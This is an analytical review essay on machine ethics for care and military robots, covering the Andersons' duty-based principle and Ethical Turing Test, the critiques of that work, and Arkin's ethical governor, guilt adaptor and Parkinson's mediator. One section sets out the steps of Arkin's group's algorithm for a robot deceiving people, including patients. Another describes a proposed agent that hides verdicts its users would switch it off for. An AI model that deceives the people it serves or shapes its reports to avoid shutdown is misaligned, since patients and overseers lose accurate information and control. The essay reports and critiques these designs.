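Anderson and Anderson argue that such a robot can justify what it does, because each choice can be traced to a clause and each clause to its source cases. Liao and colleagues carry out the first step, tracing choices to clauses. They give each action that satisfies at least one duty an argument in its favour, and they treat each comparison the action loses as an attack on that argument. The refused-dose example has four arguments for actions and six attacks. None of the attacks is on the argument for warning, so that argument stands. The explanation for not charging is that warning does better on harm, and that this outweighs both the battery and the patient's autonomy. The explanation leaves out "good" because both actions score -1 on it.

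They leave the second half, a formal link from each clause back to its source cases, for future work. The explanation also starts from the scores, so a nurse cannot learn from it why warning scored +1 on harm. To find out, she would need the decision tree and the ethicist's examples behind it.

In his part of *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), the roboticist Alan Winfield sets the more practical standard that an elderly person should be able to ask her robot "why did you just do that?" and get a plain answer. She should also be able to ask what it would do if she forgot her medicine. The principle could supply the content of both answers, since anyone can apply it to an imagined situation.

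### The robots that ran it

The Andersons first put an ethical principle into a Nao, a small commercial humanoid robot, in a prototype they described in 2010. They believe it was the first robot to choose its actions by an ethical principle. With Vincent Berenz of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, who worked on robot control, they later built the six-action version, first on a simulator and then on a physical Nao. The team's software filters the sensor readings, keeps an estimate of the surroundings and turns the chosen action into movement. The ethical component runs about ten times a second, so the robot can switch tasks almost at once.

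In these demonstrations, the researchers showed that the ranking could drive a machine through scripted situations, which is a real engineering result but not evidence about patients. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* points out that the published ethical robots either gather their evidence by very simple means or receive it ready-made. The paper also questions the mixture of duties, because "readiness" is mostly about battery charge while "good" is very abstract, and nobody has worked out what makes a suitable unit for this kind of reasoning. Winfield wrote in 2019 that the only explicit ethical agents were a handful of laboratory prototypes.

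### The Ethical Turing Test

To check the principles themselves, the Andersons adapted Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence, which compares a machine's answers with a person's to avoid arguing about what "intelligent" means. In their Ethical Turing Test, an ethicist and the system each choose the ethically preferable action in the same dilemmas. The system passes if a significant number of its answers match the ethicist's.

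Five ethicists, including one from the project, took the test. Each answered 28 multiple-choice questions across four domains, including medication reminding and assisted driving. GenEth had produced one principle for each domain. Of the 140 answers, 123 (88 per cent) matched the system's.

That is a good result for a method that learns from a few cases per domain, but it is weaker evidence of generalisation than it looks, because about 60 per cent of the questions came from the training cases. GenEth's principles reproduce the verdicts in those cases by design, so these questions tested whether other ethicists agree with the people who trained the system, not whether the system can handle a new case.

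The new cases made up roughly 11 of the 28 questions, or 55 answers. Given the overall figure, agreement on these cases could be anywhere from 69 per cent, if all 17 mismatches fell there, to 100 per cent, if none did. The project's ethicist gave a fifth of the answers. If that ethicist always matched the system, the other four matched it on 95 of 112 answers, or 85 per cent.

The mismatches also bear on the Andersons' requirement of consensus. On some questions all five ethicists may have rejected the system's answer, and so could still have agreed with each other. But the number of mismatches, seventeen, is not a multiple of five, so the ethicists must have split on at least one question and could have split on as many as seventeen. Some of those questions may have been training cases.

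The Andersons value the test because it holds the principle to a high standard and because a rising number of matches would show progress, and it works well for that purpose. But it compares only verdicts, so a system could pass by reaching the right answer for the wrong reasons. The questions also state the relevant facts, so the test doesn't examine the robot's perceptions or its decision tree. Only ethicists took part, so nurses and patients, whose shared norms are another possible source of judgement, had no say in what counted as a match.

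### Should a robot rely on ethicists' intuitions?

In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim accept that a machine needs principles but object to where the Andersons get them. They argue that moral intuitions shift with irrelevant details of a situation, and that professional ethicists are not clearly better than anyone else. Part of the case for automation is that people make mistakes, so it seems odd to train the machine on people's intuitions. Hooker and Kim acknowledge in a footnote that their evidence about professionals is indirect. The survey they cite looks at whether ethicists live up to their beliefs, and provides little evidence of how well they judge cases.

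The Andersons reply that thinking about ethics for a long time does produce expertise, and that they use only cases on which the experts agree. Anderson and colleagues expect such agreement about care robots to be common, because people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat each other. They would not let a machine act on its own where there is no consensus.

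Hooker and Kim answer that a machine may have to choose anyway, since doing nothing is also a choice. In the case of the refused tablet, the obvious way to leave the decision to a human is to call the nurse, but whether to call the nurse is what is in dispute. So the Andersons' rule can only work earlier, when somebody decides whether to use robots for a job at all. It doesn't help with a disagreement that nobody noticed until the robot was already on the ward.

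Hooker and Kim also object to how the Andersons' system scores violations of autonomy. Suppose a company lets a manager go to prison on false testimony because this will please the media and raise the share price for ten thousand stockholders. To forbid this, they say, the system would have to score the violation of her autonomy at -10,001, although the same act would score only -2 if there were a single stockholder.

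The system doesn't add up scores, although this objection assumes it does. In MedEthEx, a lead of three on autonomy decides the case whatever the scores on the other duties. But the objection does identify a weakness in the later principles. GenEth's medication principle no longer has that protection, and the eldercare robot's clause on harm lets a single step of harm outweigh any loss of autonomy.

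Hooker and Kim would derive the robot's rules from consistency. On their view, every action rests on reasons and so has the form of a plan: if these conditions hold, do this. A plan is ethical only if it passes three tests:

- Its reasons would still hold if everybody with the same reasons acted on them.
- It does not interfere with other people's own ethical plans.
- Among the plans that pass those tests, none can be expected to produce more utility.

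Violating autonomy means interfering with someone's plan. If a patient would rather the nurse didn't know something, the robot goes against her preference by reporting it, but the report does not stop her from doing anything, so it does not violate her autonomy. If the institution would withdraw a privilege after a report, the robot may notify the nurse only if the patient gave informed consent beforehand and had a realistic alternative to consenting.

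This gives a definite answer, sometimes the opposite of the Andersons'. When a patient declines a drug that would make her slightly more comfortable, the Andersons' ethicist says to leave her alone. Under Hooker and Kim's assumptions, notifying does her some good and breaks no rule, so the robot should notify. Their autonomy test would also fail to protect the patient who does not want her son to learn that she is ill, unless his knowing would block something she plans to do. Many nurses would find that hard to accept, and would naturally explain why by appealing to an intuition about the case.

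The approach also depends on human judgement at other points. Hooker and Kim allow interference with behaviour that has no coherent rationale, so somebody has to decide whether a confused patient's refusal has one. They concede that programmers must still identify the plans to be tested, but consider this a question of fact.

### One duty instead of several

In *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, Lucas and Comstock (2015) argue that it is a mistake to rely on several duties. They argue that people and machines both have one overriding duty, which is to bring about enough expected welfare. Their view, satisficing hedonistic act utilitarianism, holds that happiness is the only good and that an action is right if it produces an adequate amount of happiness, even if another action would produce more.

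The Andersons favoured Ross's duties partly because they allow for "needed exceptions" to absolute theories. Lucas and Comstock argue that this begs the question. A moral theory should determine whether the exceptions we ordinarily make are justified, so its agreement with them doesn't count in its favour.

They imagine a future agent, HedonMed, and compare it with EthEl, an earlier robot design by the Andersons that used the MedEthEx principle to time reminders and reports. HedonMed would respect autonomy because feeling in control of one's life is a large part of happiness. On rare occasions it would override a fully autonomous refusal for the sake of welfare, which EthEl would never do. If Paul wanted a drug for a small, tolerable pain and Peter, who is nearby, would die without it, HedonMed would give it to Peter.

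Lucas and Comstock expect HedonMed to reach much the same verdicts as EthEl at first and to diverge as it gathers information. When HedonMed lacks the time or data to calculate, it falls back on rules of thumb. They say that the technology for full calculation does not exist yet and that rule-based defaults are reasonable until it does. The two approaches would therefore differ little in a robot built now.

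Their account of EthEl wrongly describes it as adding up the three duty scores and choosing the action with the larger total. For the patient who refuses an antibiotic on religious grounds, adding gives 3 for trying again to persuade him and -2 for accepting his refusal, so EthEl would try again. The ethicists judged that his refusal should be accepted, and the learned principle gives the same answer. The error matters for their argument because a simple sum makes the Andersons' method look like a crude version of a welfare calculation.

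Lucas and Comstock would have HedonMed withhold any verdict so shocking that its users would switch it off. A nurse could then never be sure that its advice was what it had calculated to be best, whereas she can at least read the clauses of the Andersons' principle.

### Does a care robot need moral reasoning at all?

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins reject all the usual reasons for building artificial moral agents. They say that if the aim is to prevent harm, people should call the goal a safe robot. They also argue that a machine can work in a morally charged situation without having a moral role. Their example is Corti, software that listens to emergency calls and estimates whether the caller is having a heart attack, while a human operator makes the decision.

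In the joint response, the Andersons accept that distinction but deny that safety is enough. They hold that ethics is about taking the best action available, which can involve some harm, as when a robot pushes a child over to keep him from running in front of a car. Fabio Fossa, another contributor, imagines a robot that keeps feeding a patient of sound mind after she has decided to stop eating. The robot never hurts her, but something is still wrong. Misselhorn (2019), in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, argues that even if machines should not replace human carers, a care system will have to regulate its own behaviour morally in many situations.

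One contributor, Alejandro Rosas, disagrees with the Andersons. He thinks today's care robots can do without moral reasoning, because programmers can work out the right response to each set of facts and write it into the program.

The eldercare robot is simple enough to support his point. Its ten yes-or-no perceptions allow at most 1,024 combinations, so the designers could compute the top action for each one in advance, and a robot reading from the stored list would behave the same way. But it could no longer explain its actions by the clauses of the principle, and the designers would have to redo the list whenever an ethicist changed a verdict. These are good reasons to use a principle during design, but weaker reasons to run it on the robot, at least until the robot's situations are too varied to list.

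Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also doubt that people can agree on which ethics to program. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, reply that healthcare already has broad, though not universal, agreement on its bioethical principles. A case that van Wynsberghe and Robbins raise, in which an elderly person asks the robot for a fourth glass of wine, shows how far this agreement goes. The Andersons treat it as a conflict between respecting autonomy and preventing harm, and would have the robot follow any instructions from the patient's doctor. Erica Neely agrees that a robot responsible for someone's health should probably refuse, but thinks the damage to health would probably not matter in palliative care if the wine did the patient good. The same duties apply in both settings but carry different weights, so the robot has to identify which setting it is in.

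The Andersons hold that their machines lack the qualities that make people answerable for what they do. They think this is good, because they want people to blame the designers and builders for a machine's unethical behaviour. The robot's structure would help to identify who made a mistake. A wrong report to the nurse could come from a faulty sensor, a bad score in the decision tree or a bad clause, and different people are responsible for each.

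### Work since then

The projects since 2018 that the Andersons list on their website, Machine Ethics, concern explanation, public opinion in policy decisions and computational ethics. Other researchers have approached the medication problem differently. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) describes a reminder robot that combines character traits with learning from moral exemplars, people whose conduct is worth copying. If the resident tells it to snooze, it waits three steps and follows up. After three follow-ups, it also considers recording or reporting the missed dose. Two ethicists commented on its behaviour, which is a useful check but weaker evidence than measuring agreement on set questions. The robot is similar to the Andersons', but the study does not replicate their results.

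The company behind ElliQ put its ethics in a guidance document for the robot's developers rather than in the robot itself. Berlinger and colleagues analyse this document, which the company's data scientists, design engineers and behavioural scientists wrote for themselves and keep revising. Two of the paper's authors worked on the company's documents, so this is partly an insiders' account. The guidance tells developers what to consider and leaves the moral reasoning to people, as van Wynsberghe and Robbins want.

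## How does Arkin's ethical governor hold a robot to fixed rules?

Arkin's governor also leaves the moral reasoning to people, but their conclusions are built into the robot. Lawyers and officers settle in advance what the robot must never do and when it must act. Programmers turn those decisions into logical statements that the governor can evaluate. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, call the governor a "bolt-on component" that sits between the control system and the motors. They named it after the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine within safe limits.

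### Why the design began with military robots

The US Army Research Office paid for the project. Its aim was to give an autonomous robot "an artificial conscience", according to the Georgia Tech Mobile Robot Lab's *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment (ARO)*. In Weng's 2017 interview, *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, Arkin says his interest began at a 2004 symposium on robot ethics, where he learned about the Geneva Conventions. Robots were starting to leave the laboratory, and he felt partly responsible for where they went.

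Designers of moral rules have an unusual advantage in war, because states have already agreed on many of the rules and written them down. But people often break these rules. Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* cites a 2006 survey of American soldiers and marines in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's Office. About 10 per cent reported mistreating noncombatants, and only 55 per cent of soldiers and 40 per cent of marines agreed that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant. Arkin argues that a robot need not protect itself when it is unsure what it is looking at, and that engineers can build it without fear or anger. He expects it to behave better than soldiers, though not perfectly.

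This argument is specific to war. A nurse deciding whether to report a missed dose is not under fire, so a robot's indifference to its own safety gives it no advantage over her. But Arkin and his colleagues believe that the governor's components also suit homes and healthcare, and in 2017 Arkin told Weng that the whole point of the architecture was to be general.

They did expect healthcare to need rules in a different form. They write the laws of war in first-order predicate logic, which states facts about things and what follows from them, because those laws say fairly plainly what they forbid and require. For healthcare they recommend deontic logic, which has terms for "obligatory", "permitted" and "forbidden", because the reasoning there goes deeper than applying a list of existing laws.

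### The checks, in order

The software stores each rule as a record containing its type (prohibition or obligation), its source, whether it is active on this mission, a short and a full description in English, and a logical form that the computer can evaluate. The English descriptions let the robot tell a person which rule stopped it, but they do not affect the verdict.

The governor as built covers only the use of force. Before it runs at all, people must have authorised force for the mission and accepted responsibility for it. Each time the control software proposes to use force, the governor then does the following:

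1. It turns sensor data, mission data and outside intelligence into logical assertions, such as "the target is near a medical facility", and posts them on a shared list called the evidence blackboard. It works these out afresh for every proposal.
2. It checks that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. If not, force is off the table, and the robot can try to get a better look.
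3. It evaluates the prohibitions. All of them must come out false. If a single one is true, the governor suppresses the action.
4. It evaluates the obligations. At least one must come out true, or the governor suppresses the action.
5. It searches the available ways of acting for one that is likely to achieve the aim with the least harm to bystanders. If none keeps the harm in proportion to the aim, the robot holds back.

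When a prohibition blocks an action, the governor also notifies the robot's planning software, which can look for an alternative, and reports to the human operator which rule the action would have broken.

Step 4 is unusual in requiring more than permission. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, want a written obligation behind every lethal act, partly so that one can trace who is responsible for it. Before a mission, the operator has to read each obligation, with an explanation and a justification, and accept it by ticking a box.

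Because of the order of steps 3 and 4, a prohibition always overrides an obligation when the two conflict. Under Ross's duties or the Andersons' principle, the weightier consideration wins instead. Suppose a care robot had one rule against disclosing anything a patient has asked it to keep private, and another that obliged it to report a missed dose of a heart drug. If a patient asked it to keep a missed dose private, the governor would block the report, however much danger she was in.

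Arkin and his co-authors borrow from the political theorist Michael Walzer, who allowed that a leader might override the laws of war in the face of an "imminent catastrophe". They would let a human commander do this after a warning and an explicit acceptance of responsibility, but they would never let the robot do it.

A further limit matters more in a care home than in war. An obligation in this design can confirm an action that the control software has already proposed, but it cannot start one. Suppose a patient refuses her heart drug and the robot's task software proposes to continue its rounds. Unless somebody has written a prohibition against moving on, the governor allows this and never applies the duty to notify the nurse. This bias is sensible for lethal force, where holding back is usually the safer mistake, but in care it can do harm, as in Scheutz's case of the patient in pain.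 Arkin's later version, which mediates between Parkinson's patients and their caregivers, does intervene on its own initiative.

### The funeral

The group tested the governor in MissionLab, their own simulator for robot missions. In one scenario, a simulated unmanned aircraft patrols an area where it may use force and finds a group of enemy fighters at a funeral. The researchers based this scenario loosely on a 2006 news report that the US military had declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. They set the control software to propose force against any enemy it identified, so that the governor would have proposals to block.

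One of the active prohibitions comes from the laws of war and protects cultural property. Its logical form has two parts:

- TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

The rule prohibits an attack when the robot has identified the target and the target is close to a cultural landmark. The simulation counts the cemetery as a landmark, so both conditions are met. The governor suppresses the attack at step 3, without checking the obligations or searching for the least harmful option, and sends the reason to the planning software so that the human commander can see it.

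The verdict matches what the real commanders did, but the rule contains nothing about a funeral. It would have applied to the same fighters resting in an empty cemetery, but not to a funeral in an open field, although most people who think it wrong to attack a funeral would mention the mourners before the cemetery. In the field, step 5 might still have stopped the attack, because the mission was of fairly low importance and allowed little harm to bystanders, but only if the robot had recognised that some of the mourners were civilians.

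When they set up the scenario, the researchers also had to decide that a cemetery is a cultural landmark. The rule's description mentions buildings dedicated to religion, art and science, and a cemetery is not obviously one of them. Their reading is reasonable, but it was made in advance, and the governor only looked up the result. A hospital that wrote "do not disturb a patient during a family visit" would likewise have to decide beforehand whether a phone call from a daughter is a visit.

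### A number called guilt

A second component, the ethical adaptor, deals with actions that turn out worse than expected. It keeps a single number, which the researchers call guilt, and takes options away from the robot as that number grows.

The formula comes from a psychological model by Smits and De Boeck of how likely a person is to feel guilty in a given situation. Arkin's group used the same expression for an amount of guilt in place of a probability:

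- Guilt = a(β - θ)

Here β is how strongly the situation can cause guilt, θ is a threshold set for each robot before the mission, and a is a scaling factor between 0 and 1 that depends on how important the mission is. The adaptor calculates β as a weighted sum of four kinds of harm, plus a term from the operator.

After the robot uses force, it estimates the resulting harm and compares this with the estimate it made beforehand. If the harm exceeds the earlier estimate by more than a set margin, the adaptor calculates the guilt and adds it to the running total. Criticism from a human operator can also raise the total. Only an operator override can lower it during the mission.

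The robot's weapons fall into groups by how destructive they are. Each group has its own threshold, and the most destructive group has the lowest. When the total passes a group's threshold, the robot can no longer use the weapons in that group. At the maximum it can't use any weapons, though it can still do other work, such as observing.

In the published example, the robot expects no harm to civilians or their property. Forces on the ground then report two civilian deaths, and the robot detects serious damage to a nearby building. The adaptor treats the robot as having underestimated each kind of harm by one step.

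| Kind of harm | Amount | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casualties on the robot's own side | 0 | ∞ | 0 |
| Civilian deaths | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Civilian deaths beyond what the target's importance allows | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Damage to buildings beyond what the target's importance allows | 1 | 25 | 25 |

The mission is of medium importance, which makes a equal to 0.75. The sum leaves out θ and the operator's term, which amounts to setting both to zero:

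- 0.75 × (2 + 50 + 25) = 0.75 × 77 = 57.75

The robot loses its most destructive option at 57.75 out of a maximum of 100. After a second incident with more civilian deaths, it reaches 100 and loses its remaining options.

Arkin and colleagues say they chose the weights arbitrarily, as placeholders for a demonstration. But the structure of the sum has consequences that better weights would not necessarily remove.

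The robot's guilt depends far more on underestimating harm than on the harm itself. The two deaths contribute 2 of the 77 points, and the other 75 come from the robot's underestimates. If the robot had predicted both deaths, and the target had been important enough to allow them, they would have added at most 1.5 points. They might have added none, because the robot's self-assessment leads to guilt only when the harm exceeds the forecast. This fits the researchers' intention that only unintended effects should cause guilt. It also makes some sense as engineering, since a robot that forecasts badly should use less destructive weapons. But the score measures forecasting error rather than how much harm the robot has done.

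Another problem is that importance lowers the score twice, once for the target and again, through the scaling factor, for the mission. The factor is 1 for a mission of low importance, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high, so the same incident produces 77, 57.75 or 38.5 points. With a maximum of 100, two such incidents would remove every option on a mission of low or medium importance, and it would take three on a mission of high importance. The researchers' reason is that a more important aim can justify more harm, but the two heaviest rows in the table already count only the harm beyond what the target's importance allows.

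The infinite weight is meant to ensure that any casualty on the robot's own side produces maximum guilt, but it needs careful programming. In the standard arithmetic that computers use for decimal numbers, zero times infinity gives the special value "not a number", and a test of whether that value exceeds a threshold is always false. A program that copied the published line literally would therefore never take any option away. The demonstration did take options away, so the group's software must have handled this case separately.

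The adaptor doesn't work out what the robot did wrong. The design includes a review after each mission that could add new prohibitions to the governor, but the group had not built it. Without that review, the robot only becomes more cautious in general. Arkin and his colleagues argue that a robot that can stop using its weapons after an unexpected result is better than one that can't. This argument is weaker in a care home. A robot that twice misjudged how upset patients would be when it woke them could lose the option of waking anyone until the end of its shift, even if the next patient needed to be woken for insulin.

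### A robot that may deceive its patient

Arkin's group also studied when a robot should trust a person and when it should deceive one. They define deception as a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator. Their method uses an outcome matrix, a table of what each party gains or loses for every combination of their actions. The robot goes through these steps:

1. It checks whether the situation warrants deception. Its own result must depend heavily on what the other party does, and the two parties' interests must conflict, each beyond a set threshold.
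2. It finds the other party's action that would be worst for the robot, and constructs a false table in which that action looks less attractive and the alternatives look better.
3. It goes through the false signals available to it and picks the one that, by its model of the other party, will produce a belief closest to the false table.
4. It sends the signal, then chooses its own action from the true table.

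In one example, a robot hides from an enemy in one of three corridors. It gains 10 if the enemy searches an empty corridor and loses 10 if the enemy searches the one the robot is in. The robot goes left and leaves muddy tracks leading to the centre.

The researchers mention care as another use for deception. They write that patients with Alzheimer's disease may need to be deceived to receive proper treatment, so a robot may sometimes have to deceive in order to act morally. But the test in step 1 is strategic, and neither of its conditions concerns right and wrong. If a patient refuses her tablet, the robot's success depends entirely on whether she swallows it, and she wants the opposite. Both conditions hold, so the test would flag her refusal as an occasion for deception whether she was confused or clear-headed. The researchers add only that the robot must be able to produce a convincing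 false signal, and they leave the ethics of such a robot to further investigation.

The same paper ends with a plan for protecting people's dignity in their relationships with robots. Dignity here covers a person's autonomy, privacy, freedom from strong or continued pain, and self-respect and sense of identity. One proposal is to write these protections as logical constraints and have the governor enforce them. But a prohibition on encroaching on a patient's autonomy would block the deception that the paper earlier calls potentially moral, however much the patient would benefit, because prohibitions always take priority in the governor. Without the prohibition, nothing would protect clear-headed patients, so designers would need a rule with an exception for people who cannot understand their treatment, and the robot would need some way to tell who those people are.

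Arkin returned to the subject in Technology and Society's *Ethics of Robotic Deception* (2018). By then his group had demonstrated four kinds of robot deception: hiding from an enemy, misdirecting others by changing behaviour, feigning strength, and deceiving someone for that person's own benefit. The last kind doesn't fit well with a definition based on benefit to the communicator. He contrasts Kant's view that lying is fundamentally wrong with the consequentialist view, which might favour deceiving a patient with dementia or a panicking person in a rescue. He doesn't take a side, but he notes that researchers in the area had no guidelines.

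### What critics object to

Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics who wants a ban on autonomous weapons, makes the main case against the governor. Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, calls it a "back-end system" that depends entirely on information from other systems that nobody has built yet. It has no sensors of its own and cannot tell a baby from a wounded soldier. If the perception software supplies false information, the governor will apply the correct rule to that false information.

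Arkin accepts this dependence. He and his co-authors assume that robots will one day identify targets accurately and attach a measure of uncertainty to each identification, which they say is beyond the state of the art in most situations. Arkin also lists better perception among the "daunting problems" that remain. The certainty check in step 2 helps a little because it holds the robot back when its measured certainty is low, but it doesn't protect against wrong identifications made with high certainty.

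In a care home, the corresponding assertions would be ones like "the patient is in pain" or "the patient understood the question". These may be harder to establish than the presence of a cemetery, which is marked on the map.

Sharkey's other main complaint is that the governor enforces law without any capacity for moral judgement. He says it has no method for working out how the laws of war apply in a particular context, or for resolving conflicts between laws in a novel situation. He divides proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. Software can help with the easy problem, which is choosing the least harmful way to carry out an attack. The hard problem is deciding whether the aim justifies an attack at all, and Sharkey thinks this takes a responsible human commander.

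He overstates when he says the design has no inference engine, because the prototype evaluates logical rules against evidence. It also has a fixed way of settling conflicts between a prohibition and an obligation, but no fixed way of judging which matters more in a given case. He and Arkin disagree less about the hard problem than their tone suggests. Arkin told Weng that a human assigns the military necessity of a target, so the robot never has to judge what the aim is worth.

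Arkin argues that a robot doesn't need human moral judgement if its job is narrow enough. In *Counterpoint*, Arkin (2015) relies on the idea of "bounded morality", which means keeping to moral standards in the situations the designers had in mind, such as clearing a room or guarding a perimeter. He told Weng that nobody can at present capture all of human morality, or even all the laws of war. He also said his group had left machine learning out of the military system because it feared that a robot would start to generalise about its targets. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin likewise holds that engineers can build robots that comply with the law better than soldiers do, without reproducing people's full moral faculties.

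This is a fair answer to the charge that the governor lacks moral judgement, but the guarantee holds only in situations that the rule-writers foresaw. They might foresee the situations that arise on a medication round, but probably not all those that arise when a robot shares a flat with an elderly person for years.

Sharkey also objects to the vocabulary, borrowing the computer scientist Drew McDermott's phrase "wishful mnemonics" for names that describe what a programmer hopes software does. In his comparison, the owner of a care home saves money by turning the heating down until residents suffer hypothermia, and a court makes him install a thermostat fixed at a safe temperature. The court acted morally, but nobody would call the thermostat ethical. Sharkey sees the guilt variable as the same sort of device, a number that switches something off at a threshold, and suggests calling it a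 "weapons disabler".

Arkin and his colleagues say in a footnote that the guilt variable can change the robot's behaviour, but that they do not mean the robot feels anything. They are less careful about compassion, contending that a robot which strictly follows the laws of war exhibits it because those laws already embody compassion for civilians and the wounded. Sharkey replies that his refrigerator would then be compassionate for never keeping food from his children. He is right to object to the words "guilt" and "compassion", but his comparison with a thermostat doesn't quite fit. A thermostat turns the heat back on when the room cools, whereas the guilt variable stays up until a person intervenes, more like a blown fuse.

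The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that it would be unjust to blame a commander for a war crime that an autonomous robot commits. Arkin and colleagues answer that the problem is solvable if people explicitly accept responsibility at every stage, including those who write the rules and those who translate them into code. In a care home, a manager might tick the boxes for rules that a software company wrote. She would know what she had approved, unlike with a system whose rules she had never seen. But a ticked box cannot show that she foresaw how the rules would work together.

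### The evidence so far

The published tests of the governor and the adaptor all ran in simulation. The researchers wrote the scenarios, the rules and the numbers, so the tests show only that the software applies its rules in the intended order and reports the right reason for a refusal. They do not show how often a robot with real sensors would reach the right verdict, or compare the system with human soldiers, although Arkin's case for the design rests on that comparison. He calls the work "baby-steps" towards the goal and a proof of concept that nobody should field. He supports a moratorium on autonomous weapons, but not an outright ban, until researchers find out whether such systems can protect civilians better than soldiers do.

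By 2017 only the healthcare version had been tested with people. Arkin told Weng that his group was testing it with people aged 50 or older, but not yet with Parkinson's patients, partly to find out which rules were correct.

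## What changed when the governor was moved to patient care?

Parkinson's disease gradually takes away a person's control of their muscles, including those of the face. Many patients develop facial masking, which leaves their faces blank whatever they feel, and their posture and tone of voice also become less expressive. Pettinati and Arkin, in *Towards a Robot Computational Model to Preserve Dignity in Stigmatizing Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, cite research in which caregivers judged patients with more masking to be less sociable, less mentally able and more depressed. According to Briggs, Scheutz and Tickle-Degnen, in *Are Robots Ready for Administering Health Status Surveys?*, even trained professionals react to the masked face when they know they shouldn't.

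Pettinati and Arkin (2019) give the example of a patient who sits quietly while her caregiver wonders aloud whether she needs more support and says she seems depressed. The patient isn't depressed. She has worked hard at her treatment and feels good about her independence, but she needs the caregiver's help and doesn't want to disagree openly.

Arkin's group at Georgia Tech and a group at Tufts University, which included Scheutz and the occupational therapist Linda Tickle-Degnen, worked for five years on a robot that could sit in on such conversations. Arkin writes in *Ameliorating Patient-Caregiver Stigma in Early-Stage Parkinson's Disease using Robot co-Mediators* that the aim was to give each person a true picture of what the other was experiencing, not to "fix" the relationship. The plan reused the ethical adaptor and the governor from the military design. The adaptor would use gestures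 to deal with small misunderstandings, and the governor would step in when someone behaved unacceptably.

### A governor that starts actions

In *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, Shim and Arkin keep the first half of the original governor, which posts assertions about the situation on a blackboard and checks rules against them. A mediator needs more responses than permitting or refusing force, so they replaced the constraints with if-then rules, each with an extra field naming the response it triggers. The new governor can also start an action itself, which the original could not.

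Prohibitions also now limit what the patient may do, whereas in the military governor they limited what the robot could do. Shim and Arkin list four prohibitions and two obligations, but the software treats both types alike. If a rule's condition is true, somebody has broken the rule and the robot responds. The robot doesn't repeat a remark that has already failed, but otherwise the governor doesn't check whether the robot's own intervention is acceptable, so the designers have to decide that when they write the script.

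| Rule | Condition | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Yelling | The patient's voice exceeds his usual level by a set margin for a set time | Asks if he is upset, or suggests calming down |
| Foul language | He uses more than a set number of foul words | Same as for yelling |
| Interrupting | He talks over the caregiver, and it is more than an "uh-huh" | Same as for yelling |
| Withdrawal | His voice stays below a threshold for a set time | Remarks that he is quiet, asks him to answer, or tells a joke |
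| Staying seated | The seat sensor detects nobody for a set time | Asks him to come back and continue |
| Safety | The situation matches a known risk to him or the caregiver | Says it isn't safe and asks them to stop |

The rules on yelling, foul language and interrupting draw on a manual for outpatient treatment of substance abuse, along with general advice on anger and handling angry patients. The rules on withdrawal and staying seated come from Tickle-Degnen's work on rapport between therapists and patients. Shim and Arkin chose behaviours that a robot could detect systematically, and left out subtler signals, such as a slight change in what someone says, until the technology improves.

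The risks in the safety rule are specific to each patient. The system encodes them before the session from the patient's medical history and doctor's instructions. Shim and Arkin leave the other thresholds to be set by experiment.

### One raised voice, step by step

The figures in this example are invented, but the steps are those of the published design.

1. During the first few minutes, the robot measures the patient's average voice level as 60 decibels. The designers have set the margin at 10 decibels and the time limit at 3 seconds.
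2. The patient speaks at 74 decibels for 5 seconds. The software posts two assertions on the blackboard: that his voice is over the threshold, and that it has stayed there too long.
3. The yelling rule joins these two conditions with AND. Both are true, so the rule fires.
4. The software sorts all the rules that have fired by priority. If the safety rule had fired as well, the robot would say the safety sentence and add only those anger gestures that its body could perform at the same time.
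5. Only the yelling rule has fired, so the robot picks a sentence and a gesture at random from the anger set. It turns its head to the patient and says, "Let's calm down now."
6. If he yells again, the robot treats that response as ineffective and tries another.

Comparing the patient with himself makes sense because some people are louder than others. But a patient who arrives angry will set a high baseline and can then shout without triggering the rule. The rule also applies regardless of why he is shouting. If the caregiver has just talked about him as though he were not in the room, the robot will still tell him to calm down, and it will seem to the caregiver to be taking her side.

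A Parkinson's expert in occupational therapy reviewed an early version and asked that the interventions "do not blame patients". The substance-abuse manual advises staff to say that the behaviour is not allowed and to state the consequences if it continues. The robot's published lines are much gentler, but they are still mostly triggered by things the patient does wrong.

### What older viewers thought

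By 2017 the group had built the governor into a humanoid robot. Winfield and colleagues report in *Machine Ethics*, the introduction to a journal's special issue, that the robot could detect how loudly the patient spoke, when he stood up to leave and when the adviser asked him to take a medicine. The group staged four scenarios: yelling, quietness, leaving and safety. In the safety scenario, the robot might warn the adviser that the patient's records showed an earlier reaction to the medicine.

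According to Shim's project page, *Intervening Ethical Governor*, the researchers recorded the scenes, showed the videos to people aged 60 or over and interviewed them about whether the robot had responded appropriately. Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz (2020), in *Assistive robots for the social management of health*, report nine participants. The participants judged the safety intervention the most appropriate of the four.

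One possible explanation is that the earlier reaction both triggers the safety rule and is the reason for the warning, so anyone who hears the warning can see why the robot gave it. The other rules respond to signs that something may be wrong, such as a loud voice or an empty chair. Nine people are too few to establish much, though, and they were watching the robot correct someone else. A viewer may find it polite for a robot to call a patient back to his chair, while the patient finds it humiliating.

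Briggs and colleagues did work with patients, analysing interviews with 13 people in the early to moderate stages of Parkinson's. A human and a remote-controlled robot each asked every participant half of a standard questionnaire about living with the disease, and the human could use only phrases that the robot also had. The participants preferred the human, but the robot did equally well at maintaining their dignity. This is encouraging for a robot that asks questions and listens, but it is weak evidence about one that tells people off, since this robot never corrected anybody.

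### Measuring shame against empathy

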